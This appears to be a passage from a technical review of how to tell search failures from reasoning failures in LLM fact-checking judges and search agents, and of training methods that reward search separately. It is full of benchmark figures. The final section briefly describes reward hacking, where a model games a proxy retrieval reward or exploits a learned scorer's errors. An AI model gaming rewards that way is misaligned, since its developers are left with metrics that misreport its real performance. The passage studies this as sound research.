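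A paired comparison uses the same problems in two forms, one with every necessary fact in the prompt and one where the model has to find the facts. It measures how much worse the model does across the whole set when it has to search, but it doesn't show whether search or reasoning caused any single failure.

Tests that rerun a judge also need repeated runs, because a verdict that becomes right after the developer adds a passage might have become right without it. Pavlíček and colleagues sent one model the same 293 requests twice, with settings that should have made its output repeatable, and 20 verdicts changed.

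### Arithmetic with the facts hidden

In *GSM-Agent*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025) built a paired comparison from GSM8K, the grade-school word problems that Uesato and colleagues had used. They separated each problem's question from its facts and turned each fact into its own document. One question asks how much more Kelly paid than Becky in May 1990. To answer it, the model has to find both people's price labels, order records and discounts in a database of 32,315 documents, which it searches five results at a time. The team kept only problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could solve when given the right documents, so arithmetic should not be the obstacle.

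GPT-5 solved 67% of the problems when it had to search, about 33 points less than when its prompt contained all the documents. Some models lost up to 80 points. DeepSeek-V3, one of the worst affected, solved 19% and averaged fewer than one search per problem, compared with about ten for GPT-5. Newer models would probably do better, but the method still applies.

The team also recorded how often each model found every relevant document, which adds a trace to the comparison.

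| Model | Setting | Found every document | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | full database | 52% | 67% |
| o3 | full database | 53% | 68% |
| o3 | one-sixteenth of the database | 75% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | full database | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | one-sixteenth of the database | 47% | 35% |
| Kimi K2 | full database | 24% | 37% |
| Kimi K2 | told to keep searching | 44% | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | full database | 17% | 20% |
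| Llama 4 Maverick | told to keep searching | 32% | 13% |

GPT-5 must have answered at least 15% of the problems correctly without finding every document. With the smallest database, GPT-4o had every document but still answered at least 12% of the problems incorrectly. Finding every document was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct answer.

The rows for Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Maverick show that a better search can do little to improve accuracy. When the team told these models to continue each time they tried to stop, both found complete evidence much more often. But Kimi K2's accuracy rose by only about 3 points, and Maverick's fell, although the repeated prompting may itself have disrupted Maverick's answers.

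Searching explains only part of the 33-point gap for GPT-5, because a model that searches also has to read the right documents among irrelevant ones. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Aegis* that such clutter can cause errors. Their agents sometimes failed at simple operations, such as averaging a list of times they had already retrieved, but the model consistently got the average right when given only the list.

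The complete-evidence test replaces what the judge found with a set of reference passages. This both supplies the missing evidence and removes irrelevant material, so the test can't separate the two effects. To isolate the effect of missing evidence, a developer would have to add the reference passages to everything the judge had already retrieved.

### Following the evidence through a fact-checker

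Pavlíček and colleagues published an unusually detailed trace of this kind in November 2026. In their fact-checker, a search returns up to 40 passages, and a selection step passes at most eight of them to the judge, a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5. The judge marks whether each passage supports or refutes the claim, writes a justification and fills in a verdict field. A program then applies validation rules, which replace the verdict with "not enough information" if the judge's reply does not back it up.

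The team used 293 claims. Of these, 193 came from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, two datasets of claims about Wikipedia content, and 100 came from AVeriTeC, which contains real-world claims with evidence from the web. The team checked each claim under two conditions. In the first, the judge could search only a small store of evidence that annotators had selected: 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0, and one to ten items for each AVeriTeC claim. In the second, it searched the full collections of 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and 55 million passages from archived web pages.

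The small stores made searching almost trivial. A single search gave the judge complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had reference evidence. The fact-checker still got 78 of the 293 claims wrong, including 56 where the judge had the complete evidence. On AVeriTeC its accuracy was 65%, slightly lower than if it had answered "refuted" every time.

When the evidence was complete, the most common error was excessive caution. The fact-checker answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that the annotators had labelled supported or refuted, and the judge had complete evidence for 33 of them. The judge itself abstained on 15 of those 33, and on the other 18 it gave a definite verdict that the validation rules overturned. A developer who saw only the final verdicts might wrongly conclude that the system should search more.

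The 15 abstentions suggest that the judge applied a stricter standard of proof than the annotators did. One passage described a film as science fiction, but the judge did not count that as refuting the claim that it was a horror film. In four cases the evidence traced a claim to a satirical or fabricated news site, and the judge's stated reason for abstaining was that the passages did not address the event itself. These interpretations are tentative because Claude proposed the categories and no human independently validated them. The split between 15 and 18 is more reliable because it comes directly from the saved replies.

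One validation rule caused eight of the 18 overturned verdicts. When a claim contains a reporting word such as "said" or "declared", the rule uses a second model call to check whether the passages establish who said what and when. The program also applied the rule to a claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states", because it mistook "states" for a verb. Across all the claims in the small stores, the rule removed ten verdicts, seven of them correct. Together, the validation rules reduced the number of correct verdicts on AVeriTeC from 71 to 65.

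### The Labor Day verdict

One FEVER claim is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found the annotated sentence, which says that the holiday honours those contributions. The judge concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted and marked the passage as refuting it, but entered "supported" in the verdict field. The validation rules require a supporting passage for a "supported" verdict, and there was none, so the program changed the verdict to "not enough information".

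The final verdict was wrong even though the search and the reasoning were both right. An outcome reward would have penalized both for a mistake in filling out a form. The rule detected a real contradiction but could only abstain.

Five of the 18 overturned verdicts followed this pattern. In all five, a program that took the verdict from the judge's marks on the passages would have been right. Pavlíček and colleagues also gave identical evidence to ten judges from eight model families and found the same kind of contradiction in eight of them. Across those judges, the marks pointed to the right verdict in 19 of 27 cases, so taking the verdict from the marks would often help but not always work.

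The ten-judge test also shows why a reader swap needs care. Every judge answered "not enough information" on between 17 and 82 of the 215 claims that annotators had labelled supported or refuted. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model did so least often, on 17 claims, while a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model did so on 28. A larger model is therefore not automatically a stronger reader, and a developer should first test the replacement on claims known to have complete evidence. The team had not traced the evidence in this test, so the results don't show how many of the abstentions were reading mistakes.

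### When the evidence is harder to find

With the full collections, accuracy after a single search fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER, from 74% to 57% on FEVER 2.0 and from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC. Judging by the trace, the search now seems to be mostly at fault.

| Errors on claims with reference evidence | Small stores | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| Evidence in the collection, but the search missed it | 0 | 28 |
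| Search found it, but selection dropped it | 2 | 3 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Complete evidence reached the judge | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

The Wikipedia claims do not fit this account well. The judge received complete reference evidence for 109 of them, down from 127 with the small stores. Yet in both conditions, it gave the right verdict on 101 of the claims that have reference evidence. Other passages may have been good enough, so a missing reference passage does not prove that the search caused an error.

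Nearly all of the fall on Wikipedia came from claims the annotators had labelled "not enough information". The judge got 49 of these 65 claims right with the small stores but only 14 with the full collection. For most of these claims, the small stores contained nothing on the subject, so it was easy to abstain. The full Wikipedia has pages on these subjects, and the judge usually gave a definite verdict after reading them. If the labels are right, the larger collection exposed a weakness in the judge's reasoning rather than in its search. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the new verdicts were justified.

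The AVeriTeC figures for the small stores and the full collections are hard to compare because the team defined complete evidence differently for each. In the small stores, evidence was complete if the annotators' written answers reached the judge. In the full collections, it was complete if the judge received at least one passage from every web page the annotators had cited, even if that passage was not the relevant one. The annotators' answers can also state a fact-checker's conclusion outright, so replacing them with raw web pages makes both searching and reading harder.

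All 37 errors with evidence missing from the collection were on AVeriTeC claims, but missing pages do not explain the whole fall in correct verdicts. For the 39 claims whose cited pages were all available, correct verdicts fell from 26 to 13. For the 60 claims with a page missing, they fell by a slightly smaller share, from 38 to 23.

Searching more did not recover the loss. The team tried a gate that checked after each search whether there was enough evidence, a controller that planned its questions in advance, and an agent that chose its own search tools. In a rerun designed to reduce random variation, the gate gained one to four points and used more than twice as many model calls as a single search. Planning the questions in advance brought no clear gain.

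The agent made eight to eleven model calls per claim. It scored 4 points higher than a single search on FEVER, 5 lower on FEVER 2.0 and 6 higher on AVeriTeC, but all three differences could be due to chance. On 714 Wikipedia claims that the team had not used before, it scored 1.5 points lower, which could also be due to chance. Part of the problem was that the agent lost evidence it had found. Its searches on the original Wikipedia claims found complete evidence for 98 of them, but it passed complete evidence to the judge for only 85.

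These results come from one small model, and the team had used the 293 claims while developing the system. A stronger model might plan its searches better.

### Why other studies blame different skills

Three other studies counted the causes of failure in very different tasks. In *PlaylistEval*, Islam and Song (2026) tested judges that choose the better of two answers about a video collection roughly 100 hours long. The best judge chose correctly 75.4% of the time, while people agreed with the intended choice in 93.0% of a sample. The researchers then examined 100 errors by the four strongest judges.

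Song and colleagues labelled 142 failed attempts by agents at tasks such as changing flight bookings and managing medical records. In *OdysseyArena*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) examined 47 failures by Gemini 3 Pro in environments with hidden rules, such as a panel where one switch can change several lights.

| Study | Failures counted | Share blamed on search | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
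| Pavlíček and colleagues, small stores | 62 | 3% | mostly errors with complete evidence |
| Pavlíček and colleagues, full collections | 90 | 76% | mostly errors with complete evidence |
| Islam and Song | 100 | about 61% | reasoning 16%, unsuitable video frames 15%, misperception 6% |
| Song and colleagues | 142 | 27% to 30%, depending on the model | misuse of information, running out of turns or tokens |
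| Xu and colleagues | 47 | 81% (38 failures) | memory 27, repeated invalid actions 13, planning 2 |

Averaging these shares would be meaningless because they depend so much on the task. The first two rows used the same claims and judge, and the share changed with the evidence collection alone. Shares varied just as widely among the agents Song and colleagues studied. With GPT-4.1, 91% of failures on medical records came from not reaching all the necessary data, while 75% of failures on airline bookings came from misusing information the agent already had.

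The studies also label failures by different rules. Song and colleagues label only the first subtask that fails, so they don't record any reasoning mistake that follows an early search error. Xu and colleagues allow several labels for each failure. Of the 47 failures, 38 involved exploration and 27 involved memory, so at least 18 involved both.

In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) look for the decisive error, the one whose consequences best explain the failure. They reject a general rule of choosing the first error, because a capable agent may correct it.

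Studies even define search and reasoning failures differently. Bi and colleagues classify missing information as a reasoning failure, whereas someone reading a trace would usually attribute it to the search. Xu and colleagues count settling on a strategy without testing alternatives as an exploration failure, although another team might call that poor reasoning. In the video study, "unsuitable frames" means that the search found the right 30-second clip but none of the sampled frames showed the decisive moment. Counting this as a search failure would raise the share of failures attributed to search from 61% to 76%.

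Automating the labels does not yet solve the problem. In tests by Bi and colleagues, the best model prompted to attribute failures, GPT-5.1, was only 18% accurate. Their own method, which first converts the record into a structured graph of reasoning and actions, reached between 28% and 54% on a dataset of planted faults.

The share of errors attributed to a cause also does not predict how much fixing that cause will improve accuracy. When Islam and Song restricted the material to the two video segments that contained the evidence, about an hour in total, Qwen-3.7-Flash's accuracy rose only from 67.5% to 73.6%. That removed about a fifth of its errors, far less than the 61% attributed to retrieval. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 61% comes from the errors of the four strongest judges, which did not include this model. The model also received only 128 frames from the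 hour, which could still miss the decisive moment.

A test can also mislead by giving the model too much information. When Xu and colleagues told models the hidden rules of the lights puzzle, the strongest ones succeeded almost every time. Gemini 3 Pro had averaged 44% without the rules. But a model that knows the rules no longer has to experiment or infer them from the results. The test therefore shows that discovering the rules was the hard part, but not whether the models chose poor experiments or drew poor conclusions from them.

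### Testing the search without a verdict

*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tests models on three tasks that require no final judgment. In one, a model queries points on a hidden curve that has one tall, narrow peak among many lower ones, and its score is the highest value it finds as a fraction of the maximum. In the other two, the model searches for high rewards in a branching tree or tries to satisfy as many hidden logical conditions as possible. The researchers know the best possible score for each task.

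The table gives average scores with 48 queries. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. The simple programs take only a few lines of code and combine broad sampling with closer search around promising results.

| Task | GPT-5 | Simple program |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden curve | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Branching tree | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Logical conditions | 0.78 | 0.84 |

The models tended to settle early on a decent result and search near it. In tests with two of the models, larger query budgets helped them less than they helped the programs.

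Dividing the 48 queries among independent runs and keeping the best result usually raised the score. With four runs, GPT-5-mini improved from 0.77 to 0.91 on the hidden curve. JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that one long run could do at least as well by asking the same queries, so the models scored lower in a single run because they used their queries badly, not because they had too few.

Another experiment suggests that poor searching is partly due to poor reasoning. The researchers periodically replaced the history of queries with a summary of the results so far, including the regions the model had not explored. With six summaries, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 0.33 to 0.62 on the hidden curve. The summaries contained no new observations, so the model must have been making poor use of results it already had.

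### When blame has no single answer

A bad inference can lead to a bad query. If a judge misreads the Acme founder's birthplace as Lyon, it has no reason to look up Alder. The trace would then show a missing passage, so the search would appear to be at fault even though the misreading caused the error.

It is also hard to assign blame for omissions like the one in attempt D at the Acme claim. In the medical tasks that Song and colleagues studied, the software returned only part of a patient's record by default, and agents often continued without requesting the rest. That omission was the mistake, and each request they did make could still be valid.

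Experiments can also fail to divide the blame, because the value of one repair may depend on whether the developer has already made the other. Suppose a judge has these accuracies, which are invented:

| | Judge's own reasoning | Perfect reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence the judge found | 50% | 55% |
| Perfect evidence | 60% | 95% |

Perfecting the evidence adds 10 points if the developer does it first, but 40 if the reasoning is already perfect. Perfecting the reasoning adds 5 points if done first and 35 if done second. The earlier accuracy formula gives this pattern for a judge that finds the evidence about one time in seven and reads it correctly 60% of the time.

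If neither repair spoils a verdict that was already right, the two together correct 45 errors in 100 claims, and at most 15 of these could be corrected by one repair alone. At least 30 need both, so there is no fact about which skill was to blame for them. Averaging each repair's gain over the two orders in which they can be applied credits evidence with 25 points and reasoning with 20. This is a reasonable convention, but it does not predict what either repair would achieve on its own.

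Song and colleagues saw a similar effect when they changed the tools in the medical tasks, for example by having the software report how many records remained. GPT-4.1's ten navigation failures disappeared. But some agents now retrieved so much data that they ran out of tokens, which caused four new failures, and another agent broke a rule. Total failures fell from eleven to five.

### Choosing a test

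The right test depends on what the developer wants to decide and what material is available.

| What the developer wants to know | Suitable test | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where evidence was lost | Trace it from the collection to the judge | Reference evidence and saved records | Other evidence may have been sufficient |
| How much a better search could gain | Rerun the judge with complete evidence | Reference evidence and repeated runs | Clean evidence also removes clutter |
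| Whether the judge misused what it found | Give the same evidence to another reader | A reader that is demonstrably stronger | The reader may know the answer already |
| What searching costs across a set of tasks | Supply the facts, then make the model find them | Problems available in both forms | Cannot explain a single failure |
| Whether a particular action mattered | Return to that step and try an alternative | A replayable environment | Cannot undo real actions such as sending an email |
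| Which skill to improve first | Measure all four combinations of evidence and reasoning | Complete evidence and a stronger reader | Costs more runs, and a stronger reader is still not perfect |

For a fixed collection with annotated evidence, tracing is a sensible first step because it requires no new runs of the judge. A complete-evidence test can then show whether the gaps found by tracing affect the verdicts. A judge that searches the live web usually has no reference evidence, and the pages may change before anyone can repeat the search. In that case, a reader swap is more practical if the developer saved the text the judge read.

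Pavlíček and colleagues also recommend recording the verdict before and after any automatic correction, which requires no extra annotation. By doing this, they found that their validation rules had overturned 18 of the 33 verdicts that looked like failures to find or use evidence.

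## Can training give search and reasoning separate credit?

Knowing whether search or reasoning is failing helps only if training can target that skill. A reward for the verdict alone gives both skills the same credit, so several methods from 2025 and 2026 add a sub-outcome, a checkable intermediate result such as whether the search found the decisive passage.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models and examines 42 of them closely. The obstacle that methods in those 42 most often addressed, in 32 papers, was that nobody can directly check whether an intermediate step is correct. Zhang also ranks the kinds of evidence that a step deserves credit. The strongest comes from restoring the exact state before the step, trying a different action and comparing the results. By that standard, most sub-outcomes are proxies, because they tend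 to accompany success but don't prove that the step caused it.

### Search first, answer second

In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined how a 3-billion-parameter model searched after Search-R1 training, which rewards only the final answer. In 23.36% of attempts, the model repeated a query, sent an invalid one or never searched at all. It retrieved the known answer in 43% of those attempts and 64% of the others. But two-thirds of the attempts that failed to retrieve the answer had none of these faults.

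Their method, DeSA, trains the model in two stages:

1. The model earns 1 if the known answer appears anywhere in the text it retrieved, and 0 otherwise. Its own answer earns nothing.
2. Training continues from that model, which now earns 1 if its final answer matches the known one, and 0 otherwise.

The first stage directly rewards f from the earlier accuracy formula, so the value of a good search no longer depends on how well the model reads.

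| Model | Attempts with faulty searching | Known answer retrieved | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 23.36% | 59.50% | 36.0% |
| DeSA after stage 1 | 14.60% | 62.55% | 29.2% |
| DeSA after stage 2 | 6.96% | 64.50% | 40.3% |

Faulty searching halved again in the second stage, when only the answer earned a reward. Outcome training can evidently improve searching in a model that already searches fairly well.

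To test whether separating the two stages matters, Wang and colleagues also trained a model on both rewards at once, with equal weight. It averaged 35.0% over seven question sets, compared with 36.3% for DeSA and a published 33.6% for Search-R1. The gains from adding the search reward (1.4 points) and from separating the stages (1.3 points) are both small, and Bamboogle, the smallest set, accounts for about three-quarters of the first and two-fifths of the second.

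The first stage also has to end at the right time. After about 50 training steps, the model's answers suddenly got worse while its retrieval score kept rising. Wang and colleagues switch to the second stage just before this drop. When they switched after 100 or 200 steps instead, the model needed much more training to recover. Because the first reward doesn't score answers, a developer has to monitor them separately to time the switch.

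### Correcting credit within each attempt

Grounded Credit Assignment (GCA), Liu and colleagues' method, keeps the reward for the answer throughout training and slightly changes how it divides that reward within each attempt. A program sorts the attempts into four types, by whether any search returned text containing the known answer and whether the final answer was right. It then divides each attempt into segments. "Useful search" covers the searches up to the first one that returned the answer, and "other search" covers the rest.

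The table shows the sign and relative size of the correction for each segment.

| Type of attempt | Useful search | Other search | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: found evidence, right answer | +0.5 | −0.1 | +1.0 |
| B: found evidence, wrong answer | +0.5 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| B: found evidence, ran out of turns | +0.5 | −0.1 | 0 |
| C: no evidence, wrong answer | – | 0 | 0 |
| D: no evidence, right answer | – | −0.2 | −0.1 |

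Type C needs no correction because the search and the answer both failed. The method applies the penalties for type D only if the document collection contains the answer. Otherwise, it leaves the attempt out of the update.

The advantage of token t becomes

$$A_t = A + 0.2\,|A|\,k\,c_t$$

where A is the attempt's ordinary advantage, k is the number from the table, and c_t is a weight between 0 and 0.5. For positive corrections, the weight is larger on tokens the model was unsure about, such as a decisive search term. For negative ones it is larger on tokens the model chose confidently, such as a wrong year. The correction can't exceed 0.2 × 1 × 0.5, or 10% of the advantage, so it never changes the sign.

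Suppose an attempt found the evidence but gave a wrong answer, and its advantage is −1. A token in the useful search with the maximum weight gets

$$-1 + 0.2 \times 1 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = -0.95$$

while a token in the wrong answer with the same weight gets −1.10. The search still loses credit, but less than the answer does.

GCA therefore reduces but does not remove the penalty on good searches. In the earlier example where guessing beat reading, the five attempts that found evidence had a total advantage of −1.09. The largest possible correction to their useful searches would raise this only to −0.84. Liu and colleagues argue that a small correction can still matter because it is never negative on a useful search, so it accumulates over training while the ordinary credit from right and wrong answers partly cancels out.

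Their results, averaged over the same seven question sets, fit this account.

| Measure | 3B, Search-R1 | 3B, GCA | 30B, Search-R1 | 30B, GCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match accuracy | 37.4% | 43.1% | 46.3% | 52.6% |
| Found evidence | 45.8% | 64.7% | 65.1% | 71.9% |
| Right when it found evidence | 66.0% | 66.2% | 68.1% | 72.6% |
| Correct answers with evidence | 76.9% | 93.4% | 92.3% | 94.1% |

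The smaller model found evidence much more often but was no more accurate when it did. Correct answers without evidence fell from about 9 to 3 per 100 questions, so the model could probably already give some of the newly supported answers from memory. The last row also uses the same kind of text match that guided training, so exact-match accuracy is the more independent sign that the method works.

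Distinguishing useful searches from others improved results a good deal. When every search in an attempt received the same correction, exact match fell to 40.3% and the supported share fell to 82.0%.

The limit on the correction is also essential. In a run without it, the randomness of the model's word choices rose almost tenfold within 145 steps, and the model's output then degenerated. Multiplying every number in the correction table by 1.5 eliminated the 3-billion-parameter model's gain. For the 30-billion-parameter model, scaling the numbers up or down by a quarter reduced the gain from 6.3 points to 0.5 or 1.7. A team using GCA on another model will probably need to tune it again.

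### Why the published scores are hard to compare

Liu and colleagues report 36.3% for DeSA and 37.4% for Search-R1, whereas Wang and colleagues report DeSA ahead. The DeSA scores are identical in the two papers on all seven question sets, so Liu and colleagues apparently copied them and reran only Search-R1. The order changed because Search-R1 scored higher in the new run.

A third paper, *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026), lists Search-R1 scores that average 32.5% for a model of the same size. The baseline varies by almost five points between papers, nearly as much as GCA's gain. Liu and colleagues ran both methods in the same setting, so that gain is more credible than a comparison between papers.

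The strongest competing method was GiGPO, published in 2025, which scored 42.1%, one point below GCA. GiGPO finds states that occur more than once in complete attempts, then compares the actions the model took from the same state. Suppose that in two attempts at the Acme claim, the model had just established that Mira was born in Alder. If it looked up Alder in one attempt and stopped in the other, GiGPO could compare those two actions directly. The method requires attempts that pass through matching states, but no test for evidence.

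GiGPO's high average comes from Bamboogle, where it scored 64.1% against GCA's 39.2%. On the other six datasets, GiGPO averaged 38.4%, GCA 43.7% and Search-R1 38.9%.

### Moving credit between steps

AREW, the method Zou and colleagues designed to counter self-locking, needs only a rough mark for each step: +1 for good, −1 for bad and 0 for no opinion. It marks both the questions a model asks and the way it updates its estimates after each reply. The rules depend on the task:

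- **Film preferences.** A question gets +1 if it involves a real trade-off, and an update gets +1 if it brings the estimate closer to the user's true taste.
- **MediQ (medical interviews).** A question gets +1 if it is new and the patient gives an informative reply. The update then gets +1 if the estimates change at least as much as they would have after the reply "Unknown".
- **FloDial (fault diagnosis).** A question gets +1 if the user answers "yes", 0 for "no" and −1 for "unknown". After a "yes" or "no", the update gets +1 if confidence in the true fault rises.

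These marks are crude. The MediQ rule for updates checks only whether the model reacts to new information, not whether it reacts correctly. In FloDial, a "no" answer earns no credit, even though it may rule out as many faults as a "yes".

AREW changes the advantage of step t to

$$A'_t = A_t + \lambda u_t$$

where λ sets the strength of the change. If n₊ steps in the trajectory have positive marks and n₋ have negative ones, u_t is 1/n₊ for each positive step, −1/n₋ for each negative step and 0 for the rest. The changes add up to zero, so AREW moves credit between steps and leaves the trajectory's total as it was.

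Suppose a trajectory has three informative questions and one repeated question, and λ is 0.3. AREW adds 0.1 to the advantage of each informative question and subtracts 0.3 from that of the repeated one. If every step started with an advantage of −1, the informative questions end up at −0.9 and the repeated one at −1.3. When all of a model's attempts earn the same reward, every step starts at 0, and the values become +0.1 and −0.3, so AREW can still train the model. GCA can't, because its correction is a percentage of the advantage. At the end of GCA's training run, 70% of groups still had identical rewards.

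Zou and colleagues also work out how accurate the marks need to be. To a first approximation, marking questions changes the gain in informativeness from one update by

$$\eta W(2\,\text{Acc} - 1)$$

where η is the size of the update and W is the total weight of the marked steps. Acc is the weighted share of marks that correctly indicate whether an action was better or worse than average for a perfect reasoner. The marks help if Acc exceeds one half.

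The weights are larger for steps where the choice matters more and where training changes the model more. Suppose nine marks on trivial steps are right, each with weight 1, and one mark on a decisive step is wrong, with weight 11. Acc is then only 9/20, so the marks do harm overall even though nine-tenths of them are right. The derivation also leaves out how crediting one step affects the model's choices at other steps.

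The table gives success rates for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Task | PPO alone | AREW, questions only | AREW, questions and updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, two attributes per question | 24.0% | 46.0% | 49.3% |
| Films, three attributes per question | 18.3% | 32.0% | 80.3% |
| MediQ | 50.5% | 57.3% | 61.3% |
| FloDial, easy | 37.3% | 43.7% | 41.0% |
| FloDial, hard | 21.3% | 36.0% | 42.3% |

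The largest gain came in a film task, where a program has access to the user's true preferences and can check every update against them. In MediQ, where the scoring is less precise, the gain was about 11 points.

To test how much error AREW tolerates, Zou and colleagues flipped marks at random.

| Share of marks flipped | Films, three attributes | FloDial, hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3% | 36.0% |
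| 10% | 40.0% | 30.3% |
| 20% | 65.0% | 29.0% |
| 30% | 31.3% | 27.6% |
| 40% | 22.3% | 30.6% |
| 50% | 30.3% | 23.3% |
| PPO alone | 18.3% | 21.3% |

Every noisy version beat PPO, but the film scores didn't fall steadily as more marks were flipped. The model did much better with 20% of marks flipped than with 10%. Flipping half the marks makes them random, so the formula predicts no benefit on average, yet the film score was still 12 points above PPO. Results probably vary a lot between training runs. The test suggests that AREW can tolerate some errors, but it doesn't establish a safe error rate.

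### Crediting each new fact

*Dense Process Supervision* introduces FactAgent, which has to write down what it learns. After a search, the model can "assert" facts, which adds them to a store it uses for later searches and the final answer. Training rewards facts that tend to appear in successful attempts, so nobody has to label them.

First, a program groups facts with the same meaning across several attempts at one question. It then estimates the success rate for each fact as

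$$P = \frac{s + 0.5}{n + 1}$$

where n is the number of attempts that asserted the fact and s is how many of those succeeded. The added constants stop a single lucky success from producing an estimate of 100%. The fact's utility V is P minus the success rate of the whole group.

Suppose a judge had made the four Acme attempts this way. Two of the four verdicts were right, so the group's success rate is 0.5.

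| Asserted fact | Attempts | Right verdicts | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira founded Acme | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Mira was born in Alder | 3 | 1 | −0.125 |
| Alder is in France | 1 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Alder is in Germany | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Mira was born in Lyon | 1 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Lyon is in France | 1 | 1 | +0.25 |

The reward for asserting new facts is the change in

$$\Phi = \tanh\Big(\sum V\Big)$$

where the sum covers all the different facts in the store, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. Repeating or rephrasing a fact earns nothing. When attempt A adds "Alder is in France", the sum rises from −0.125 to +0.125, which gives a reward of about 0.25. The assertion keeps 80% of this (0.20), and the search that supplied the fact gets 20% (0.05). Training adds half of each amount to the ordinary advantage of that action.

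The example also shows the same weakness that Monte Carlo labels had. The false statement about Lyon gets a positive utility, while the true statement about Mira's birth in Alder gets a negative one. Attempt B therefore gets 0.46 in total, and attempt A only 0.12. A fact may also look useful because the judge tends to assert it in attempts that would have succeeded anyway.

The rewards helped on ordinary questions. A 7-billion-parameter FactAgent answered 51.2% of all questions correctly, but only 40.5% when trained on the outcome alone. When searches got no credit, the score fell to 45.4%, with a larger drop on questions that need several facts. But the outcome-only version also scored below Search-R1, which the paper lists at 43.2%. Having to assert facts seems to hurt a model that isn't rewarded for asserting them well, which makes the gain from the new rewards look larger.

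### Checking each move with a solver

In some tasks, a program can work out the best next move. In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) use such programs to score a model's moves during training. A move generally earns +1 if it is among the program's preferred moves, 0 if it is another legal move and −1 if it is illegal.

The experiments used three puzzles. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, a search algorithm finds the shortest solutions. In Sudoku, the program uses the known solution and the current constraints. In Minesweeper, it uses the visible board to calculate how likely each square is to hide a mine.

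Minesweeper is the closest of the three to a judge's work, because each move reveals evidence. The program has no access to the mine locations, so a guess with the lowest available risk earns +1 even if the guess hits a mine. This scoring judges a decision by what the player could have known at the time, much like the approval in MONA, the earlier method in which an overseer scores an action before seeing its result.

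At every state, the model proposes four moves and training compares their scores. The model then plays one of the best, which leads it towards more promising states.

| Puzzle | Before training | GRPO, outcome reward | Verifiable process rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 5.2% | 12.2% | 28.4% |
| Sudoku | 0% | 29.0% | 80.6% |
| Minesweeper | 0.2% | 4.2% | 32.6% |

The methods differ in more than their rewards, since the solver also influences which states the model sees and the methods used different amounts of computation. When Yuan and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels on legal Sokoban moves, success fell from 28.4% to 14.6%. With 40% flipped, it was 16.8%, so again the results did not follow a steady trend.

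Most judging tasks have no such solver, so the team also tried a stronger language model as a substitute. In a customer-service test, DeepSeek V4 Flash suggested actions at each state, and the model being trained scored points for matching them. It succeeded on 46.4% of held-out airline tasks, compared with 34.8% for GRPO, and on 55.3% of retail tasks, compared with 43.4%. In telephone support, which was not part of training, it reached 22.5%, barely above the 20.2% it had before training. Training with GRPO instead lowered the success rate from 20.2% to 13.5%.

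### Which signals carry over to verdicts

DeSA and GCA both look for the known answer in retrieved text, a test that fails for verdicts such as "supported".

In their audit, Liu and colleagues ran the text match on the annotated evidence for 5,481 yes-or-no questions in HotpotQA, and it missed the answer in 3,235 of them. The other 2,246 matches are unreliable too, because the program looks for a string of letters anywhere in the text, so "no" matches "know" and "north".

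This could be a serious problem for GCA. If no passage contained the word "supported", GCA would treat every correct "supported" verdict as an answer from memory. If the program's own searches also failed to find the word, GCA would leave all those verdicts out of training.

| Signal | What it needs | Use for a yes-or-no verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Known answer appears in a retrieved page | The answer's text | Fails |
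| Search finds annotated evidence | Passages marked by people | Works, but misses other sufficient evidence |
| Action reveals a new fact | A way to recognize new facts | Works, but also credits irrelevant facts |
| Confidence in the right verdict rises | The right verdict and stated confidence | Works if stated confidence is meaningful |
| Fact often appears in successful attempts | The right verdict and several attempts | Works, but lucky guesses add noise |
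| Better action from a repeated state | The right verdict and matching states | Works if states recur |
| Rule or solver approves the action | A written procedure or a solver | Works only where one exists |

The most direct replacement for checking whether the search found the answer's text is to check whether it found annotated evidence. GCA's four types and its corrections can stay the same, with "found the answer's text" changed to "found the annotated passages". FEVER and similar fact-checking datasets already have such annotations. But GCA would treat a correct verdict as unsupported if it was based on other, equally good passages. The direct effect would be small, since the correction for type D is at most 2%. In DeSA's first stage, the same error would mean that the search received no reward.

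A judge investigating a claim could get +1 whenever a search finds a fact that is not yet in its record, and nobody would need to know the correct verdict to give that mark. Rule checkers don't need the verdict either. In one customer-service experiment, Zou and colleagues gave negative marks for malformed tool calls, failed operations and repeated actions. A program can detect the same problems in a judge's searches. These rules catch wasted actions, but they can miss a pointless search that is valid and not a repeat.

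Fact utilities are less reliable for verdicts because a judge can guess the right one. If two attempts assert the same irrelevant fact and each then guesses between two verdicts, both will be right a quarter of the time. When they are, the fact gets an estimated success rate of 0.83.

Liu and colleagues suggest another replacement, a model that checks whether a passage supports the answer, but they haven't tested it. It would work for any verdict, but because it is a learned scorer, the judge might learn to exploit its errors, as solvers did with process reward models.

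### When a proxy brings back reward hacking

A model can also hack a sub-outcome that a program checks. The clearest case is DeSA's first stage, where the retrieval reward kept rising after the model's answers had begun to fail. The program measured retrieval correctly, but retrieval was only part of the task.

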